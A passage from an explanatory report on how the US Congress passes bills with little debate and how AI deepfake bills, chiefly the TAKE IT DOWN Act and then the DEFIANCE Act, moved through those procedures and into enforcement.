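# Which AI bills pass quickly with little debate in the United States, and what that means for safety law

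## How Congress passes a bill with little or no debate

Most measures that pass the United States Congress get only minutes of floor debate. The Senate, with 100 members, and the House of Representatives, with 435, each have a quick procedure for measures that few or no members oppose. Leaders use these procedures for naming post offices as well as for programmes that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some artificial intelligence (AI) bills have passed this way, mostly harm-specific bills, which each target one identified harm, such as publishing fake sexual images of a real person. Broad safety bills, which would require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to manage severe risks in general, have stalled in Congress or never come to a vote. Both kinds of bill are subject to the same rules, and to understand why their outcomes differ,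 it helps to know who can stop a bill, at what point, and what the other members must do to proceed anyway.

### The ordinary route

A member introduces a bill, and the presiding officer refers it to the committee that handles its main subject. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify. It may then hold a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee doesn't have to do either, and most bills never leave committee.

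In the House, a contested bill goes next to the Rules Committee, whose 13 members include nine picked by the Speaker. The committee writes a "special rule" that sets the time for debate and the amendments members may offer, and the bill can then pass by a simple majority. According to the data analysis in Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members’ Power to Change Bills* (2026), the Rules Committee allowed no amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor in 2025. So even the ordinary route through the House sets a low standard for deliberation, at least once a bill has left its original committee.

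The Senate has no general limit on debate, and no motion that lets a simple majority end debate and pass a bill. Opponents can therefore filibuster a bill, which means keeping it from a vote by talking or using other delaying tactics. The Senate can end debate on a contested bill through a vote called cloture, which normally needs the support of 60 senators.

If the two chambers pass different versions, they have to agree on one text, either by sending amendments back and forth or through a conference committee with members from both. The President then signs or vetoes it. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by then expires. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. A bill still pending in early December 2026 has only the rest of the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

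### What one contested bill costs the Senate

*Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, a 2017 guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, shows how long a filibuster can delay a bill. In its example, the majority leader moves on a Monday that the Senate take up a bill. Opponents can filibuster that motion, so on the same day 16 senators sign a request for cloture, which would limit debate. The Senate votes on cloture on Wednesday, after a one-day wait. If 60 senators agree, opponents can still use up to 30 more hours, which run out the following Monday if the Senate spends eight hours a day on the motion. The Senate then votes to take up the bill, and supporters can request cloture on the bill itself. The same steps repeat, with a waiting day, another vote that needs 60 senators, and up to 30 more hours. If opponents use all their time, the final vote comes on the eleventh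 day of session, which is the fifteenth calendar day.

This is the delay that a losing side can impose. The supporters in the example have their 60 votes at every stage.

In the 118th Congress (2023–24), the average measure that the House considered under suspension of the rules, its quick procedure, took about 12 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025). The two 30-hour periods in the Senate example add up to 60 hours, enough for 300 House measures at that pace. The House took up 681 measures under suspension in those two years, which took about 136 hours in total.

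The comparison is between a maximum and an average, and the maximum overstates the time a bill usually takes. Opponents who have lost the cloture vote often give up the rest of their 30 hours, and the Senate can turn to other business during the waiting days. But some bills come close to the maximum. The Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* describes a 2015 bill to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline, a priority for many in the new Republican majority. The majority leader moved to take it up on 8 January. The Senate passed it 62 to 36 on 29 January, three weeks later, after a second attempt at cloture on the bill.

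A majority leader will give three weeks of floor time to only a handful of bills a year. That becomes harder to justify as a Congress nears its end, because every hour spent on one bill leaves less time for the others. A bill with wide but mild support and one determined opponent is therefore unlikely to get that much time, even when nobody doubts it would pass.

The 60-vote threshold is in dispute. In July 2026 President Trump was demanding that senators abolish the filibuster for legislation, and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, publicly pushed back (Raw Story, *John Thune drops hammer on Trump's push to rewrite Senate rules*, 2026). The Democrats take over the majority on 3 January 2027 (Raw Story, *This fix would force Trump into a suicidal move*, 2026). According to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), they are weighing five approaches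 to reform but disagree among themselves, and the President's veto could blunt even the most sweeping change until 2029. Lowering the threshold alone would let bills advance with fewer votes, but the waiting days and 30-hour periods would remain, so contested bills would still take up a lot of floor time.

### The Senate's quick route

The Senate can pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent. If no senator objects, the bill passes at once, without a recorded vote.

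The process starts in private, when a bill's sponsor or the leaders of the committee that handles it ask the party leaders to "hotline" it, meaning to send all Senate offices a message asking whether anyone would object to passing the bill by unanimous consent. *Disposition of Measures in the Senate without a Roll Call Vote* (Heitshusen and Rybicki, 2010) describes how this worked at the time. Each office had a telephone line that only received recorded messages from the two parties' cloakrooms, where party staff manage the floor. An office with an objection had to call its cloakroom back within the stated time. If nobody did, leaders treated the bill as cleared. Meanwhile, sponsors and their staff lobbied colleagues and often changed the text to win over a doubter, though according to the paper nobody can measure how much of this bargaining goes on.

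*‘Hotlined’ Bills Spark Concern* (2007), an article in the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call, reported that senators' offices sometimes had as little as 15 minutes to object to a bill. Over four days before the August recess that year, leaders sent out 153 hotline messages, 75 of them on legislative measures. Senator Jeff Sessions, a Republican from Alabama, had complained about the practice on the floor in 2006: "If the staff do not call back ... the bill passes. Boom." He said that in many offices, staff who knew nothing about a bill let it pass without telling their senator.

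An objection at this stage usually takes the form of a hold, a notice to a party leader that a senator does not want a bill to come up. No Senate rule gives holds any force. Leaders honour most of them anyway because, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* explains, a senator who objects to unanimous consent may follow up with a filibuster, which would take up the floor time calculated above. One senator's letter is therefore often enough to keep a bill from coming up. The hold need not reflect any opinion about the bill. Some senators place holds to open a negotiation, some to get advance notice of a debate, and others to punish a colleague or gain leverage over something unrelated.

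Holds began as private correspondence, and the Senate has tried twice to make them public. Under a 2007 law, a senator had six days of session to publish a notice after a leader objected on that senator's behalf. Pairs of senators could avoid publishing by taking turns. In 2011 the Senate voted 92 to 4 for a stricter standing order that cut the period to two days. The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress* prints the order under the heading "Eliminating Secret Senate Holds". Senators published 24 notices in the following two years, then 9, then 34. The Congressional Research Service warns against treating those numbers as a count of holds, because it is unclear whether the order applies to objections that senators make by telephone or in answer to the hotline. A senator may well have blocked a stalled bill even if no name appears in the record.

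A cleared bill may still be in committee. The Senate can discharge the committee, which means removing the bill from it, and then immediately pass the bill, both by unanimous consent. The wording hardly varies. A senator asks that the committee be discharged and that the Senate proceed to the bill's immediate consideration. The clerk reads the title. The senator then asks that the bill "be read a third time and passed" and that the motion to reconsider "be laid upon the table", which prevents anyone from reopening the matter later. The presiding officer answers, "Without objection, it is so ordered." The exchange takes a minute or two, often at the end of the day, when many offices have closed.

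Some bills skip the committee. In June 2015 the Senate passed a bill on replacing a veterans' hospital in Denver the same day a senator introduced it. In July 2016 it received a House bill for a commission on John F. Kennedy's centennial and passed it the same day. The Congressional Research Service describes both cases.

A senator who wants to object must reach the floor before the bill passes. In June 2020 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, was on his way there to offer changes to a bill that gave the Social Security Administration new duties without new money. The bill passed before he arrived. Even supporters were unsure what had passed. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether the measure included his own bill, the presiding officer gave the reply that Roll Call used as the title of its article, *‘The chair cannot answer that’* (2020).

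Senators also ask for unanimous consent when they know or suspect that someone will object. A request made on the Senate floor without knowing that everyone agrees is called a live request, and it is often meant to force an objector to speak in public. *Senators Can Use Made-Up Motions to Force Votes* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes one that Senator Kennedy made at a rare Sunday session. He asked the Senate to adopt a rule that would delay senators' pay until a government shutdown ended. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, objected and left the floor, so the request failed.

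A live request does not always reveal who is behind an objection, because a senator can object on behalf of an absent colleague. The senator who objects on the floor may be a party leader passing on someone else's hold. In an exchange transcribed by Vote Smart, Senator Tim Kaine asked the presiding officer whether someone who would not appear on the floor could block a live request on a nomination. He then said he had learned something about the Senate's rules that he wished he did not know.

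If a senator objects, the bill stays where it was, and the sponsor can try again the next day. The sponsor can also drop the bill, persuade the majority leader to give it floor time, or bargain. Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican with a reputation for objecting, told Roll Call that he did it to get sponsors to negotiate. In 2007 he blocked a small-business bill sponsored by John Kerry, both men compromised, and the Senate then passed it by unanimous consent. Coburn complained that sponsors more often went to the press and accused him of being against veterans or breast cancer patients. That pressure works far better for some bills than for others.

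Senators can also use unanimous consent to set the terms of a debate, which reports of Senate business often confuse with passing a bill by unanimous consent. *How Unanimous Consent Agreements Regulate Senate Floor Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) explains that these agreements can limit speaking time, list the amendments that senators may offer, and require 60 votes to pass the bill, which avoids the cloture timetable. A bill that comes to the floor under such an agreement may get a real debate and a recorded vote.

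The Senate normally passes measures without a recorded vote. Heitshusen and Rybicki found that 93% of the measures it approved from 1989 to 2008 had no roll-call vote. That figure is old and includes many ceremonial resolutions that never become law. Rybicki (2007), in *The Clearance Process in the Senate*, counted the measures that can become law separately for most of 2007. The Senate had approved 534 measures by mid-November, 497 of them by unanimous consent, but only 174 of the 497 were bills or joint resolutions, which can become law. For 114 of those 174, no senator made a statement on the floor when they passed.

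### The House's quick route

A single House member has no such power. Suspension of the rules limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote for passage. The Speaker decides who may make a suspension motion, and no member has a right to make one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2022). Usually, a committee's leaders from both parties recommend a bill to the Speaker if they think it suits the procedure. At the end of each week, the majority leadership announces the bills to be considered under suspension the following week. For the 119th Congress, the House limited these motions to Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays and dropped an earlier exception for a Congress's last six days, which leaves slightly less time for them in the lame-duck session.

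A member moves to "suspend the rules and pass the bill", and a single vote does both. Two managers get 20 minutes each for debate, and normally both support the bill. An opponent may claim half the time, but hardly anyone does. Members cannot offer amendments, but the motion itself can include changes. Half of the suspension measures in the 118th Congress came to the floor in a version different from the one introduced. Some of those changes were made in a committee markup and others in private talks, and members get no separate vote on them.

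Most motions then pass by voice vote, in which members call out aye or no, the presiding officer judges which side won, and no individual positions are recorded. A member can force a recorded vote with the support of a fifth of those present or by objecting that too few members are in the chamber. The Speaker can postpone recorded votes for up to two legislative days and hold them one after another, with five minutes for each after the first. Opponents can defeat the motion with just over a third of the votes, or 146 if all 435 members vote.

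A bill defeated under suspension of the rules can still pass, because the leadership can bring it back under a special rule that requires only a simple majority. The leadership ends a bill's chances by leaving it off the list of bills to be considered under suspension. It can also block Senate bills by not acting on them. A bill that the Senate has passed by unanimous consent is often "held at the desk" in the House, meaning that it has arrived but has not been sent to a committee. The House leadership can call it up in an afternoon or leave it there until the Congress ends, which requires no vote or explanation.

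### What the suspension figures show

The Congressional Research Service counted 545 House bills that first came up under suspension of the rules in the 118th Congress. The House passed 536 of them under that procedure, and the Senate passed 172. The President signed 261 suspension measures into law, including 89 Senate bills that the House passed in the same way. The figures below for the 117th Congress (2021–22) come from an earlier Congressional Research Service volume, *Suspension of the Rules* (2025), and those for the 116th (2019–20) come from Hudiburg (2022), in *Suspension of the Rules*.

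| | 116th (2019–20) | 117th (2021–22) | 118th (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bills first considered under suspension | 645 | 607 | 545 |
| Of these, passed by the Senate | 178 (28%) | 175 (29%) | 172 (32%) |
| Of these, became law | 172 | 173 | 172 |
| All suspension measures signed, including Senate bills | 256 | 318 | 261 |
| Average time on the floor | 13½ minutes | under 11 minutes | about 12 minutes |
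| Motions agreed to by voice vote | 77% | 29% | 66% |

Voice votes dip in the middle column because pandemic rules let any one member get a recorded vote. The third row is more surprising, because the House sent the Senate about a hundred fewer of these bills in the 118th Congress than in the 116th, yet the number that became law did not change. Three Congresses are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if the Senate's capacity and its individual members' willingness to let bills through set the limit, rather than the House's eagerness to pass them.

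House bills almost always pass under suspension because leaders choose ones they expect to get two-thirds of the vote, not because the procedure helps them. If anything, the procedure makes passage harder. In the 118th Congress, a bill on terrorist financing and the taxes of American hostages fell short of two-thirds under suspension and then passed under a special rule. Eight other House bills that failed were not brought back. The Senate's rate of roughly 30% doesn't predict how any particular AI bill will do, since the largest group of suspension measures deals with matters like naming federal buildings. The count also tracks bills by number, so it misses texts that became law as riders. These are provisions attached to a larger bill that would pass without them, typically a must-pass bill such as the annual defence authorization.

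### Quick on the floor, slow to become law

Seven in ten of the House bills in the table passed one chamber in minutes and then advanced no further. A short debate in one chamber is therefore weak evidence of whether or when a bill will become law.

Quick final passage can also follow either a long wait or almost none. A bill on Medicare and rehabilitation centres passed the Senate by unanimous consent on 9 December 2016, with an amendment, in the time it took to read the request aloud. Its sponsors had introduced it 589 days earlier. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Senate agreed on 1 September to treat an emergency spending bill as passed as soon as an identical text arrived from the House. The House passed it the next day with only a handful of members present, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day. Both examples are in the Congressional Research Service's guide to unanimous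 consent.

A bill that gets no floor debate may have had plenty of debate in committee. In 2016 the Senate took a veterans' education bill from its committee by unanimous consent after the committee had held hearings on it. A few years earlier, the Senate took a bill on testing sexual-assault evidence from the Judiciary Committee after the committee had voted to approve it. In the House, leaders sent 588 of the 681 suspension measures in the 118th Congress to a committee, and committees voted to send 506 of those to the floor. The other 82 reached the floor without a committee vote. These bills, and the Senate bills that came straight from the desk, are the ones to worry about if the Senate had not examined them either.

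A handful of facts, nearly all in the public record, separate a quick bill that members had examined from one that they had not:

- The days from introduction to the final vote. Sponsors often reintroduce a bill in one Congress after another, and each new number resets the clock, so a short interval can hide years of work.
- The hearings, on this bill or on an earlier version. A hearing on the general subject counts for less, because witnesses had no text to criticise.
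- The markups, and whether members changed anything in them. This is where a bill that later passes under suspension or by unanimous consent gets its only public amendments.
- The minutes of floor debate in each chamber. The House figures above run from the moment a member calls up the measure until debate closes, and they say nothing about whether anyone spoke against it. Rybicki's Senate count treats even a one-sentence explanation as debate.
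- The recorded votes. A lopsided roll call and a voice vote may reflect the same level of support, but only the roll call lets voters hold a member to it.
- Who could have objected. For unanimous consent the answer is any one senator, provided that the senator's office noticed the hotline in time. For suspension it is the House leadership, before the vote, and just over a third of the members voting, during it.

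These measures don't capture private negotiation, where most of the argument over a hotlined bill may have taken place. If a sponsor rewrites a definition to satisfy one doubtful office, the only trace is the change in the text. Comparing the introduced and passed versions reveals some of this bargaining, but seldom who asked for a change or what they gave in return.

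## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: a ban on fake sexual images that became law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed both chambers of Congress by their quick procedures and became law on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI or other software. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. It was one of the first major technology bills to pass Congress, according to Axios, and it took two attempts.

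### What the act does

*Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025), in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of floor proceedings, contains the Act's full text and the whole House debate. The criminal part covers authentic intimate images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone created or altered with software, including AI, and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one.

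To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published it online without that adult's consent, and that the publication was meant to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm or did cause it. They must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. If the victim is a child, prosecutors need only show that the defendant knowingly published the image in order to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire.

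The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the victim is a minor. Agreeing to be photographed, or sending the picture to someone else, does not count as consent to its publication. The act does not ban making a fake and keeping it, and it puts no duties on companies that build image generators unless they also run a platform that the act covers.

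The platform part applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' own content, and to sites that publish nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Internet access providers, email and sites that mostly publish their own material are exempt. A victim, or someone acting for the victim, sends a signed written request with contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

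The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the platform duties. A violation can cost a platform up to $53,088, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Victims cannot sue under the act, but a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let them sue over deepfakes. The criminal part took effect when the President signed the act. Platforms had a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a removal process.

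### The first attempt, in 2024

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025), a law professor's critique, traces the bill to October 2023, when classmates of two high-school students used "nudify" tools to turn photos from the students' social media profiles into fake nudes. The students' families called for a federal law at a hearing in June 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, first introduced the bill that year, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, worked with him on it.

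Cruz first tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent while his party was in the minority, but Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, objected. Cruz's side publicized the objection in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, whose full title ends with "Blocked by Sen. Booker". Booker is now listed as a cosponsor of the 2025 bill, so he and the sponsors evidently came to terms.

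On 3 December 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked for unanimous consent to discharge the Commerce Committee and take up the bill, as the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2024) shows, and the Senate passed it. The discharge was probably a formality rather than a way around the committee, which had approved the bill unanimously in that Congress.

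That left the House a month to act. On 17 December, House Republicans introduced a spending bill that included the act and would avoid a government shutdown. The Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Multiple Cruz-Led, Bipartisan Bills Included in End-of-Congress Legislation* that the act was "on track to pass both chambers of Congress". The next day, Elon Musk and President-elect Trump posted against the spending bill. A second version, on 19 December, left out the act and failed. A third, also without the act, became law on 21 December. Cruz asked the House to pass the act separately under suspension of the rules, according to Axios' *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024), but the act expired when that Congress ended.

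Axios later wrote that Musk had helped to sink the act. That was true in effect, but according to *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2025), he and Trump opposed the spending bill as a whole. The act was part of that bill and failed with it. By April 2025, the act's sponsors listed Musk's platform, X, as a supporter.

### The second attempt, in 2025

Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill on 16 January 2025 as S. 146. Four weeks later, on 13 February, Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, asked on the Senate floor that the bill "be considered read a third time and passed". According to the Congressional Record, the Senate discharged the committee, took up the bill and passed it with no speech about it between these steps. The list of actions in FastDemocracy's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* shows that the House received the bill the next day and held it at the desk.

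S. 146 stayed at the House desk for ten weeks. In April the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the act. *Sens. Cruz and Klobuchar's Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears House Committee*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, announced the approval and mentioned the tech industry rallying behind the act. Since S. 146 never left the desk, the House committee must have voted on the companion bill introduced by María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat.

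On 28 April Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, moved to suspend the rules and pass S. 146. He and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, split the 40 minutes allowed for debate. Three Republicans and three Democrats spoke, all in favour. The transcript doesn't include timings, but the speeches total roughly 2,400 words, which would take 15 to 20 minutes to deliver. That is a little longer than the 12-minute average for suspension measures in the previous Congress.

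Speakers in the House talked mainly about victims. Bilirakis said a teacher in his district had used AI to make explicit images from his students' yearbook photos, and that police could not fully charge him because existing law covered only real pictures. Dean described Jack Sullivan, a 20-year-old student who killed himself after two men extorted money from him by threatening to post intimate images. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, spoke of a 16-year-old constituent who had died after a similar scheme. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, complained that the bill "should already be law".

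Salazar said that platforms that failed to remove fake images within 48 hours would be "as guilty and as responsible as the predators who created them". The act is less severe, since a platform that misses the deadline faces a civil penalty and its managers face no prison term. Nobody corrected her or mentioned free speech, false removal requests or encrypted services, all of which critics had already raised publicly.

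Bilirakis, a supporter, demanded a recorded vote, and later that day the House passed the bill 409 to 2. With 411 members voting, the bill needed 274 votes to pass. Both opponents were Republicans, Eric Burlison of Missouri and Thomas Massie of Kentucky. Massie called the bill ripe for abuse.

| Measure | The act's record |
|---|---|
| Days from introduction to final vote | 102 for the 2025 bill; the first version dates from 2024 |
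| Hearings | At least one, in June 2024, with victims' families |
| Markups | Senate Commerce Committee in 2024; House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2025 |
| Changes to S. 146 after introduction | None |
| Floor debate on S. 146 | None in the Senate before passage; roughly 15 to 20 minutes in the House |
| Recorded floor votes | One, in the House: 409 to 2 |
| Who could have stopped it | Any senator, as Booker did in 2024; the House leadership; 138 of the House members voting |

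So members had examined the bill for longer than the 2025 dates suggest. But any bargaining that changed its text had ended before January 2025, when Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the version that became law unchanged.

### What smoothed the way

The bill had sympathetic and persistent advocates. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make fake nude images of her, and she spent the following months campaigning for a federal law. Cruz credited her and three others, Francesca Mani, Breeze Liu and Brandon Guffey, with driving the bill, and any senator who objected had to explain why to them.

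In March 2025 Melania Trump held a round table with victims at the Capitol and urged the House to act, and President Trump endorsed the bill in his address to Congress that month. Her support mattered more in the House than it would have in the Senate, because the House's Republican leaders, who would decide whether to bring the bill up, had removed it from a spending package three months earlier.

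Companies that would have to obey the act also supported it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Snap, Amazon and X among more than 120 supporting organisations. The terms were not hard for them to accept. They must act on requests but, apart from known copies, need not search for images themselves. They cannot be sued for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. They also had a year to prepare, and many already ran similar systems for copyright complaints. The act's criminal section leaves other laws in force, including the 30 state laws on sexual deepfakes, so nobody had to fight over preemption.

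Finally, the House passed the Senate's bill unchanged. Any change would have sent it back to the Senate, where one senator could have stopped it again. The House also had nearly two years to schedule a vote after the Senate passed the bill in February, compared with a month in 2024.

### The critics' case

The most common objection was the risk of false removal requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in February 2025 that people would use the process against lawful images they disliked, including journalism and satire. A request must include a statement of good faith, but the act sets no penalty for lying and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest the removal. American copyright law has a similar system, but it includes both a penalty and a way to contest removals.

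Platforms also have an incentive to remove too much. Failing to remove an image covered by the act may cost a platform $53,088, while removing a lawful one in good faith costs it nothing under the act. A small site with few staff and 48 hours to decide therefore has a strong incentive to delete first. The act requires platforms only to "reasonably comply", which gives a careful platform some leeway, though how much depends on the FTC.

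Sponsors replied that the bill was "narrowly tailored" and respected the First Amendment's protection of speech. They pointed to the reasonable-person test for fakes and the exceptions for good-faith disclosures, such as reports to the police. These safeguards are real, but they apply only to the criminal part of the bill. The removal duty covers any intimate image of an identifiable person posted without consent, with no exception for matters of public concern and no requirement that anyone intended or suffered harm. The reply therefore addressed the objection to the criminal part but largely failed to answer the one about the removal system.

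The act also created a problem for services with end-to-end encryption, which cannot read their users' messages and so cannot find an image that one user has sent to another. It exempts email but not private messaging, and it lists "messages" as a type of user-generated content. Critics feared that services would weaken their encryption to comply. The act applies only to images "published" on a platform, so a company could argue that private messages are not covered, but an explicit exemption would have settled the question.

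Critics also doubted that the FTC would enforce the act evenly. In his March address President Trump said he would use the bill for himself too, "because nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Two weeks later he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse and welcomed the act's criminal ban, warned that platforms friendly to the administration might feel free to ignore victims' removal requests, while other platforms struggled with many false ones.

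Members could not turn any of these objections into an amendment on the floor. In the Senate, a member could only object, which would block a bill against sexual abuse of children, or let it pass as written. In the House, only Bilirakis's motion could have included new language, and that would have sent the bill back to the Senate. Members could have fixed the notice system in the two committee markups, when most public attention was on the crime.

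### The record since the duties began

The FTC began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026. The previous week its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had sent reminders to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, according to the FTC (2026). It also opened a website where victims can report platforms that fail to act. A day later it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, for not giving victims a way to request removal. The FTC demanded immediate compliance in the letters but said they were not a formal finding of a violation.

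Those letters stretch the act towards the tools that make the images by treating a nudify service as a platform on which images appear. A service that returns each fake only to the customer who ordered it could dispute that. Minnesota instead banned the technology directly. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block that law in July 2026, and even Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), though unsympathetic to Musk, argues that the ban is badly drafted.

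By late September 2026, there were no publicly known FTC lawsuits or fines against platforms under the act, and the FTC was still asking victims for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Four months is a short time for an agency to build a case. Until the FTC brings one, the fear of selective enforcement remains untested, since a reminder letter to X is little evidence of how the FTC would treat X after a real violation.

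Prosecutors have used the criminal part more. In June 2026 federal authorities seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, that hosted hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. It was the first seizure under the act, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France. French police then arrested a suspect in Nice.

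James Strahler, an Ohio man with more than 100 AI models on his phone, was the first person convicted under the act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed women with threats and fake images of them, and had posted images of child abuse that he made with AI. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he received 15 years in September. His sentence also covers cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, which probably account for most of the term, since the act's own maximum is two or three years for each offence. The act still filled a gap in his case, because Ohio has no law that specifically addresses deepfakes.

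There is little evidence on whether platforms comply. A University of Michigan audit found that X removed AI-generated nudes far more quickly when the complaint cited copyright law than when it cited X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) reported this result on the day the platforms' duties began, so it describes conditions before the act applied. The result does support the sponsors' central claim that platforms act faster when a request is backed by law.

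It is still unclear what a platform must do with a removal request. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds two plausible readings of "valid request". Under the first, a request is valid once it contains everything the act asks for, and the platform must remove the image without checking the claim. Under the second, the image must actually be nonconsensual, so the platform has to investigate within 48 hours. The protection for good-faith removal fits the second reading better, because it applies only where the unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts. Platforms are therefore best protected in easy cases and exposed to liability in disputes over consent or newsworthiness. The FTC's guidance also counts messaging services among covered platforms, so the concern about encryption remains.

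No one can say whether false notices have become a problem, because the act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse. In May 2026, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asked them to add those figures to their transparency reports, arguing that the process might help victims, invite abuse, or do both. It also notes that victims may have to file repeated requests, because a generator can produce endless variations of a fake and the duty to remove copies covers only identical ones. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* adds that abusive requests could damage trust in the act.

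No court challenge to the federal act had drawn public notice by the autumn of 2026. In August, a federal appeals panel ruled that the First Amendment protects the private possession of AI-generated child abuse images if they depict no real child. That ruling has little effect on the act, which punishes publication and covers only identifiable people. A platform that wanted to challenge the removal duty would probably wait until the FTC acted against it. If the platform won, the criminal ban would remain in force, because the act provides that its other parts stand if a court strikes one down.

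## The DEFIANCE Act and the NO FAKES Act: unanimous support that was not enough

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish fake sexual images, but it gives their victims no right to sue. Two other bills would let people sue over deepfakes. The Senate has twice passed the DEFIANCE Act, which covers sexual images, by unanimous consent, but the House has never voted on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act, which covers realistic copies of anyone's voice or appearance, but a senator who had voted for it in committee then blocked it on the Senate floor.

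### What the DEFIANCE Act would let victims do

Since 2022, federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses a real intimate image of them without their consent. The DEFIANCE Act, short for Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits, would extend that right to deepfakes. The text the Senate passed, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, defines a forgery much as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. Labelling an image as fake would not protect anyone from a suit.

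A victim who had not consented could sue a person who knowingly:

- made or possessed a forgery, intending to disclose it;
- disclosed a forgery;
- asked for a forgery and received it; or
- made a forgery for any reason, if the maker knew that it was likely to harm the victim or recklessly ignored that risk.

In every case, the victim would have to show that the defendant knew the victim had not consented or recklessly ignored whether they had. A person who makes a fake and never shows it to anyone does not violate the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but could be sued under this bill.

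Victims who won could recover either a fixed $150,000 or their actual losses plus any profit the defendant had made. The fixed sum would rise to $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could also recover legal fees, and the court could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the image. The fixed sum probably matters most, because a teenager whose classmates passed around a fake nude would struggle to put a dollar amount on the harm.

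Plaintiffs' names normally appear in public court files, so the bill would let judges allow victims to use a pseudonym. Judges could also keep the images in the court's custody. Victims would have ten years to sue from the day they discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later. States could keep or pass laws that protect victims at least as well, so the bill, like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, avoids a fight over preemption.

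### One objection in 2024, none in 2026

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 12 June 2024. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), he asked the Senate to take the bill out of his committee, adopt a substitute text from himself and Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and pass the amended bill. Three other Republicans, Lindsey Graham, Josh Hawley and Mike Lee, were cosponsors.

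Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. She said she strongly supported the bill's intent but feared that it would make platforms liable for images they hosted unknowingly, and that even careful platforms would face many lawsuits. She preferred the bill by Cruz and Klobuchar, which later became the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Durbin replied that his bill created no liability for platforms and applied only to people who acted knowingly or recklessly.

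The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent later that year. House Republicans then stalled it, according to a release from Durbin's office carried by Capitol Releases, and it expired with that Congress.

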